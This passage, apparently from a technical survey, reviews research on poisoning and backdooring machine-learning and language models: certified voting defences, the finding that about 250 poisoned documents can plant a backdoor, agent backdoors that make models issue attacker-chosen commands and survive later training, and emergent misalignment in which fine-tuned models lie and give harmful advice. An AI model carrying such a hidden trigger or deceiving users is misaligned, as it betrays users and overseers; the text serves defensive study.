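Voting works well for digits, because a network can learn something about them from even fifty images and the vote removes most of the individual errors. For more than half the test digits, 250 poisoned images provably can't change the answer. Classifying photographs takes more data per model. When the training data is split into 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half the CIFAR-10 test images, so certified accuracy is below 50% even with no poisoned images.

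Results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each model uses its own part of the training data only to learn which features go with which label. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 models trained this way was 89.0% accurate, and half the test set was certified against 392 changed labels.

Later methods improved the vote but kept the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, which gives each model more data but lets a poisoned example affect more of them. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. This raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB.

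There may be little room for a fundamentally better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least s clean examples to learn, no learner can withstand more than about n/s poisoned ones out of n. Voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of this limit. The proven limits for targeted attacks have the same form, with k poisoned examples making a dataset of n worth about n/k clean ones.

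### Looking inside the voters

The assumption that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each model's vote. They then find the set of votes that would change the outcome with the fewest flips.

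The first calculation is possible because extremely wide neural networks behave like a simpler kind of model. In the simplest two-class version, each training example adds a weighted vote for its own label, with more weight if it resembles the test input. The best attack flips the labels with the most weight until the total changes sign, so counting those flips gives the exact number needed to change the prediction.

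With this information, ten models certified a median of 219 label flips on CIFAR-10, while 1,000 models certified only 173. Under the old assumption, ten models could never certify more than five flips. On MNIST, twelve models certified 356 flips and 1,200 certified 82. A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles had none beyond 500 flips.

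These results cast doubt on splitting data into hundreds of parts, at least when attackers can change only labels. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the experiments used image features learned in advance from unlabelled data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also chose settings that limit each label's influence, which can reduce accuracy.

Small parts are an even bigger problem when examples are linked. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of Cora-ML, a network of connected items, into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%. Letting the models also learn from unlabelled items raised it back to between 70% and 80%.

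### Language models that vote

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so if an attacker changes the first token, any certificate for the second no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The method can certify a response as stable, meaning the attacker can't change any token in it, or as valid, meaning the attacker can't force a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to certify because the attacker has to move enough votes to one specific answer.

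In their largest experiment, they taught a one-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would need 249 changes to make the ensemble call a different valid tool, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison shows that fine-tuning each copy on 100 examples helps, but not how much accuracy a single model would have gained from all 50,000.

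The main drawback is slow inference. Running 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster because the models could share the rest of the computation, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless, among 20 copies of three models. The certificates for open-ended text were much weaker. The table gives the share of prompts for which the response's first token provably couldn't change.

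| Changed examples | OLMo 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| 9, with a run-off vote | 62.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% |

Even with one changed example, the certified part of a response was only about six tokens long on average, or eight with a run-off.

The ensembles withstood an actual attack better than their certificates guaranteed. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, far more than 20 models can certify against, a trigger phrase made a single OLMo model mention Tesla 49 percentage points more often than a clean model did. For the ensemble, the increase was 6 points. This comparison may overstate the ensemble's advantage, because Ghitu and Wicker trained each of its models for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, which gave the ensemble's members less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

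These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, all the voters would start with the same backdoor and could all vote for the answer it triggers. Covering pretraining would mean training every voter from scratch. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens into 501 parts would leave about 26 billion for each model, enough to train a small language model but far less than developers now use. The hash would send identical copies of a document to the same part, so repeated documents wouldn't weaken this guarantee the way they weaken VaultGemma's.

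### Comparing the guarantees

Voting is a form of differential privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers a learner that picks one of the N models at random. Since k poisoned examples change at most k models, the probability of any outcome changes by at most k/N. This is differential privacy for a group of k, with ε = 0 and δ = k/N. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the randomly chosen model therefore rises by at most k/N. This bound grows linearly with k, while the factor for private training grows exponentially, which is why voting can tolerate hundreds of poisoned examples when thirteen are too many for VaultGemma's guarantee.

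The same paper combines either method with noise added to the test input. The resulting certificate also covers small changes to that input, so a faint trigger can't change the ensemble's prediction by itself. The certificate doesn't cover large, visible triggers.

The table compares the three guarantees for 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000.

| | Mixture bound | Differential privacy | Partition voting |
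|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by | Share ρ | Count k and privacy level ε | Count k and vote gap |
| Effect of the poison | Adds at most 0.5 points to the error rate | Multiplies expected loss by at most 1.1 if ε is 0.00038 and δ is zero | Can't change answers with a gap above 500 |
| Triggered inputs | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Requirement | Learner minimises the error rate | Correctly calibrated noise in training | At least 501 separately trained models |
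| Main cost | None beyond ordinary training | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy and many models to run |

Unlike the mixture bound, the guarantees for private training and voting hold even if training goes badly, but they compare the poisoned model only with what the same method would have produced from clean data. An ensemble that is right only 45% of the time on clean photographs may be too inaccurate to be worth using, even if it is very hard to poison.

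Like the mixture bound, both methods benefit from a larger dataset. If the attacker's 250 examples stay fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, the voting certificate still needs 501 models, but each one can train on ten times as much data. Private training with the same noise, batch size and number of steps uses each example a tenth as often, so it gives a stronger guarantee at the same accuracy.

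## Language models and 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

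The mixture bound explains why so little poison leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Whether it can plant a backdoor depends on how often the trigger occurs in clean text and how many examples the model needs to learn the backdoor.

### The bound for a model that predicts text

A language model processes a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its actual tokens. Log-loss is −ln of that product and has no upper limit, so the ρ/(1−ρ) guarantee for bounded losses doesn't apply.

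The density ratio still limits the increase in loss, as it did for synthetic text. If a share ρ of the documents is poisoned, an ideal model of the mixture gives each clean document at least 1−ρ times its true probability, so its loss on that document is at most ln(1/(1−ρ)) higher than that of an ideal model of clean text. This holds for every clean document, so it also holds for the average. For small ρ, the limit is about ρ. If 1% of documents are poisoned, the limit is 0.01005 nats per document, or about 0.00002 nats per token in a 500-token document.

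On poisoned documents, the same argument limits the ideal model's extra loss to ln(1/ρ). When one document in a million is poisoned, 1/ρ is a million, but its logarithm is only 13.8. This limit applies to the total over a whole document, however long it is. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the model has incurred all of the extra loss by the time it has read the trigger, and from then on it predicts the text as well as a model trained only on poison.

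A real model falls short of the ideal. Suppose, as before, that its average loss on the mixture is γ above the lowest possible, here per document. Its extra loss on clean documents is then at most

ln(1/(1−ρ)) + (γ + ρ ln(1/ρ))/(1−ρ).

The term ρ ln(1/ρ) allows for a model that does better than the ideal mixture model on poisoned documents in exchange for doing worse on clean ones. At one poisoned document in a million, this term is about 0.000014, so γ makes up nearly all of the limit. The value of γ is unknown because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text. Poisoning could also increase γ by disturbing training.

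These formulas use the poisoned share of documents, while Souly and colleagues report the poisoned share of tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion for the largest model. If clean documents averaged 840 tokens, there would be about 310 million of them, and the poisoned share of documents would be half the poisoned share of tokens. For a loss averaged over all tokens, ρ should be the token share, and the factors 1/(1−ρ) and 1/ρ apply as before.

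| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Token share of 250 documents | Clean factor | Mirror factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1.000035 | 28,600 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 1.0000105 | 95,200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1.000003 | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.0000016 | 625,000 |

If the largest model has an average loss of 2.5 per token on the mixture, its average loss on clean text is at most 2.500004. For poisoned text, the bound is 625,000 times the mixture loss, or more than 1.5 million per token, which is useless as a guarantee.

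### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models of the four sizes in the table from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained with three random seeds in each case, for a total of 72 models.

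The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They judged that a rise of more than 50 after the trigger marks clearly degraded text.

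With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves that show why 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion model after 100 to 200, and the smallest after 150 to 250, so a run with 100 documents ends before or just as the backdoor would appear.

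In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean data, so they might offset the dilution by learning faster from each example. The runs with half and double the data help to separate the two effects. At a fixed model size, a fourfold change in clean text left the number of poisoned documents needed about the same.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share much more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. They started with a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family of models, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. After the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded at similar rates whatever the share.

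The perplexity of the 72 models' output stayed low and flat when the trigger was absent. This checks the text the models wrote, not their log-loss on clean documents. A backdoored Pythia model's accuracy on eight standard tests differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. These results agree with the bound but can't test it closely, since an effect of a few parts in a million is far too small for them to detect.

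### The same count in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

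They fitted formulas to the success rates, and in these the required count grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The Llama formula is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by about 3.4. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives an 80% success rate at about 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 they describe in the runs, so extrapolating from it to larger datasets would be risky.

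The fine-tuned Llama models mostly kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The poison's effect on general ability is harder to judge, because fine-tuning did a lot of damage by itself. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, and one fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 scored 75%. Souly and colleagues suggest that more varied training data helped the poisoned model. That model refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 29% for the model fine-tuned without poison. A developer who compared only the two fine-tuned models might miss that both had become much worse than the original.

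### Why the share hardly matters after the trigger

When a prompt contains the trigger, the relevant share is the poisoned share of the training documents that contain it. Suppose k of n training documents are poisoned, and the trigger appears in every poisoned document and in a share t of the clean ones. The poisoned share of the documents with the trigger is then k/(k + t(n−k)), which depends only on k and the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. The table shows this share for 250 poisoned documents.

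| Clean documents that contain the trigger | Poisoned share of trigger documents, 250 million in total | Same, 2.5 billion in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A common word used as a trigger appears in 25 million clean documents, so 250 poisoned ones have almost no effect. But if the trigger appears in only one clean document in a billion, almost all the training documents that contain it are poisoned. When the rest of the prompt gives no clue about whether the text is poisoned, the ideal mixture model produces the attacker's continuation with the probability in the table. This probability is 100% for a trigger that never occurs in clean text, whatever the value of ρ, as in the single-example theorem.

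A fixed number of poisoned documents keeps working as the corpus grows only if the trigger is almost absent from clean text. If the trigger occurs naturally in one document in a million, a corpus ten times as large contains ten times as many clean examples of it, and the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents to maintain the same ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

A rare trigger also limits the damage to clean performance. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves this for classifiers of molecules. If a backdoored classifier agrees with a clean one on every input without the trigger, its error on clean inputs exceeds the clean classifier's by at most the chance that a clean input contains the trigger and has a label other than the attacker's target label. If one clean input in a billion contains the trigger, the backdoor adds at most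 one error per billion clean inputs. The proof assumes that the two classifiers agree on all other inputs, which real training doesn't guarantee.

### Planting a trigger as learning a rule

Bayes' rule describes an ideal model that already knows the distribution. A real model has to learn from k poisoned examples that the trigger, and not some other feature they share, predicts the attacker's answer. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, for certain classifiers, the number of poisoned examples needed to learn this doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

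In their setting, some rule in the learner's class labels every clean input correctly, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its training examples. Suppose the class also contains a rule that agrees with the correct one on clean inputs and gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. That rule fits the whole training set, however many clean examples there are, so the learner can and must fit all k poisoned examples. Because these are a random sample of triggered inputs, the learned rule probably fails to give the attacker's answer on at most about a fraction V/k of new triggered inputs, ignoring logarithms, where V is the VC dimension of the class. To bring the backdoor's failure rate down to ε, the attacker needs on the order of V/ε poisoned examples. Adding clean data rules out some candidate rules, but the remaining ones still fit all the poisoned examples, so the same bound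 applies.

The mirror bound gives the same answer. A learner that fits n examples from the mixture perfectly has a mixture risk of about V/n. Dividing by ρ = k/n cancels n and leaves a risk of about V/k on triggered inputs, so the backdoor's reliability depends on the number of poisoned examples, k. The risk on clean inputs stays at about V/n, so clean performance depends on the total number of examples.

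Manoj and Blum use the term "memorisation capacity" for a model class's ability to learn extra behaviour without changing its answers on clean inputs. A linear classifier has this capacity if clean inputs leave some directions unused, such as a corner pixel that is always black. They prove that no attack can meet their definition of a successful backdoor if the class has no memorisation capacity for the available triggers. This is true of linear classifiers through the origin when the clean inputs fill a solid region and the triggers stay inside it.

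Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who uses only labelled poisoned data can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If a training procedure can plant a rule this way, then anyone can learn the rule by running the procedure on labelled examples and checking which new inputs set off the backdoor in the trained model. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and full access to the model and its training procedure, can recover any rule the attacker planted.

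Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. For an easy rule, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. The backdoor's accuracy, which counts both missed triggers and false alarms as errors, rose with the number of triggered examples.

| Triggered training examples | Accuracy across the four models, easy rule |
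|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% |
| 100 | 53–62% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% |

For a difficult rule that combined all 16 positions using secret weights, the models' accuracy was still 50% to 51% after 10,000 triggered examples, no better than guessing. They had memorised much of their training data, with 82% to 87% accuracy on it, but had not learned the rule. In another test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, and larger sets required more examples.

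These results suggest that the figure of 250 is specific to one simple backdoor, and that a more complicated one would need more examples. They don't show whether the amount of clean data matters. In the experiment with number sequences, Kaneko kept clean text at nine times the amount of sequence data, so the clean data grew along with the poison.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

The learning argument explains why a count could matter more than a share, but not why the count is in the hundreds. For a neural network with billions of parameters, V is so large that the bound V/250 is vacuous. Kaneko also calls such bounds loose at this scale. The bound increases with model size, but in the experiments larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones.

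The argument also assumes that the learner fits every training example, which language models don't do. If the log-loss of a model with 13 billion parameters were 10 units higher on every poisoned token, its average loss on the mixture would rise by only 0.000016. A model that learned nothing from the poison could therefore fit the mixture almost as well as the best available model.

Gradient descent probably helps explain why a similar number of poisoned documents can work in corpora of different sizes. A poisoned document has a far larger share of its own batch than of the whole corpus, and the number of batches that contain poison depends on the number of poisoned documents, not on the size of the corpus. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. In their Pythia runs, the attack needed more poisoned examples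 in total when each batch contained more of them, as this idea predicts. The learning rate also matters. For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

It is less clear why the clean updates between poisoned documents don't erase what the model has learned from them. With 250 documents spread evenly, the largest model reads about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next, and the smallest reads 48 million. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it may barely change the model's response to the trigger. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated its backdoor. The learning argument doesn't explain either effect, because it ignores the order of the training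 data.

Seddik and Seddik offer their single-neuron model as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count of poisoned documents, but it only partly explains that count. The poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. By their formulas, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong to offset this drop for a linear neuron, and 2.2 times as strong for one that learns its own features, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger.

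Real training also departs from the ideal on clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models with the same architecture and number of tokens, one on clean data and one with a share ρ of poisoned tokens. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, to study general damage. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cρ^a, with a non-integer exponent a that varied with model size and training time.

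Halder and colleagues prove that smooth training problems with a single well-defined optimum normally give a = 2, as in the regression model of synthetic data, where the floor was ρ²c². They attribute other exponents to training that stops before the model has learned the slowest-changing directions, where a little poison can move it a long way. This explanation relies on assumptions about real training that they have not established. If a is below 1, the damage shrinks more slowly than ρ, so at small enough shares it would exceed the ideal model's limit of about ρ per document. Any excess would have to come from imperfect training. They also warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares, so we can't use it to estimate how much 250 poisoned documents would raise the model's error on clean data.

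### Backdoors that survive later training

Before deploying a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then train it on human preferences and often on tasks with checkable answers. Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive a realistic version of this later training. In a simplified test, fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer in English reduced the language-switching backdoor's success rate to close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor substantially.

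Hu, Hu and colleagues studied the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They tried two triggers, a string of symbols that ordinary text doesn't contain and a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

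The table gives Hu and colleagues' results after the last stage of training, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. They mainly report the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, since an attacker may need only one success.

| Model size | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, per attempt | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, per attempt |
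|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the rise comes from model size. Results also varied between runs. With the file-path trigger, three random seeds for the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 24%, 84% and a value in between.

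Later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rate was only 30% right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format of the test.

Poisoning barely changed performance on clean inputs, as the bound predicts. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, if the share of documents is similar, the ideal model's extra log-loss is about 0.001 per document. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After the later training, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger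 from the test prompts, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Their runs with less poison limit the constant-count claim. The next table gives the success rate for the rare string after the last stage of training, again counting a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
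|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three sizes, so they were not enough to create this backdoor in any run. Using 2,500 documents gave 0.0% at the two sizes tested.

Comparing the number of documents exaggerates the difference between the two studies. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. The 2,500 documents that Hu and colleagues used contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed. Even with that many, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the most successful run, and only when the agent had 32 attempts.

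Of these runs, the row for 50,000 documents comes closest to testing a constant count. Success rose from 0.6% to 20.8% and then fell to 0.8% as the model and its dataset grew, which fits neither a constant count nor a constant share. Much of this could be chance, because each cell is a single run. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results do support the weaker claim that a share as small as 0.0005% can still have some effect after all the later training.

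The effects of other kinds of poison may fade more in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred one of two named entities after training on public discussions poisoned to favour it. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. More poison had a larger effect, but at a fixed model size the count and share of poisoned tokens rise together, so these figures can't show which of them matters.

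The weak results for the rare string also show how far a real model can be from the ideal one. Ordinary text doesn't contain the string, so nearly every training document that did was poisoned. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model that sees the string should nearly always do what the attacker wanted, but the 4-billion-parameter model did so in 1.8% of attempts. Hu and colleagues tested it on conversations in a format that none of the poisoned documents used, with the string placed inside an unrelated task. Such prompts are unusual in both the clean web text and the poisoned documents, so a low loss on the pretraining mixture guarantees little about how the model will respond to them.

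## Fine-tuning on partly wrong answers: test questions outside the training mixture

Developers often fine-tune a model on a single field, but users can ask it about subjects that the fine-tuning data don't contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other fields.

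In practice, bad answers usually come mixed with good ones. The share of bad answers is then a good guide to the model's behaviour in the field the training questions cover, but it gives no guarantee about other fields.

### Inside the field

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain only medical questions, and a share ρ of the answers are wrong. Right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the same questions, so clean and poisoned inputs overlap completely. The ideal model of this mixture assigns probability ρ to a wrong answer on each medical question, so its error rate is ρ if it samples its answers. If it always picks the most likely answer instead, it makes no errors while ρ is below one half and is always wrong once ρ is above one half.

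The threshold of one half applies when each question has one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer comes in ten equally common wordings and the wrong one in two, the single most likely text is wrong once ρ exceeds one sixth.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers. They tested it on about 100 questions per field at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. The table shows the share of the model's answers that an AI judge rated poor or dangerous when the wrong training answers were obviously wrong.

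| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

Errors were rare when up to a quarter of the training answers were wrong and rose steeply beyond one half, roughly as the argument predicts. But even at 75%, the model was far from always wrong. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered nearly all these questions well, and one pass over 6,000 examples may not have been enough to override that. When 75% of the training answers were subtly wrong, the error rates were only 6% in finance, 22% in health and 10% in law, perhaps partly because the judge missed subtle errors.

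According to the paper's abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance in the field, but these figures don't support that claim. Answers did get worse in a milder way. The judge rated 89 of GPT-4o's finance answers excellent before fine-tuning and only 16 after it was fine-tuned with 10% wrong answers. Without a model fine-tuned only on correct answers for comparison, we can't tell how much of this decline the wrong answers caused.

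### Questions with no mass in the mixture

Let T be the distribution of test questions. If no input is more than K times as likely under T as under the mixture M, the density-ratio argument gives

R_T(h) ≤ K × R_M(h).

When T is the clean distribution P, K is 1/(1−ρ). But if M contains only medical questions and T includes questions about money or politics, some test inputs have zero probability under M, so K is infinite.

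Without further assumptions, no proof can use a model's risk on the training mixture to limit its risk on questions outside it. Changing a model's answers to every question outside medicine leaves its risk on the mixture exactly the same, but can raise its risk on the other questions from 0 to 1. If a share u of test questions lies outside the mixture, the mixture risk therefore can't rule out an error rate of u. The discrepancy bound for mixed sources is of little use for large neural networks.

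This is true for any value of ρ, so even perfectly clean fine-tuning data give no guarantee on questions outside the training mixture. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good code only. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, and the share of incoherent answers rose from 1% to 11%.

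Without a guarantee, the model may still behave well, depending on how it generalises. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a partial substitute for the density ratio. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure comes from the best-performing layer of each model and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content also cut misalignment by about half on average.

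### Varying the share of bad answers

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. They tested GPT-4o on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared at a share of 25% with subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% with insecure code, where the effect was mild.

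They also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A small share of bad answers can therefore affect a model even when the test detects no misalignment.

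In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted insecure code with ordinary chat instead of secure code. The table compares results on questions unrelated to the bad data.

| Experiment | Bad answers | Good answers | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild misalignment at 75% bad |
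| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misalignment from 25% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Obviously wrong finance advice | Correct finance advice | 0% up to half bad, 9.5% at 75%, 22.5% at 90% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Subtly wrong finance advice | Correct finance advice | 0% up to half bad, 5.0% at 75%, 38.9% at 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | General chat | Below 0.4% up to 90% bad |
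| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | General chat | Below 2.1% up to 90% bad |

These rows don't establish a common threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a reported rate depends on the dataset, the model, the training setup, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned.

Some effects appear at much lower shares. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed bad medical answers into general instruction data. With 1% bad answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% lower than the original model on a test of honesty under pressure, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 8% lower. Llama's deception rate on a separate test showed no steady trend. It was 25.7% with no bad answers, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Judging from the percentages, this test had only about 180 questions, so much of the variation could be chance.

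Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, added flattering but bad advice to real chat data at shares of up to 50%. As the share grew, the number of failure types that became more common rose only slightly. They measured this with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behaviour in open conversation.

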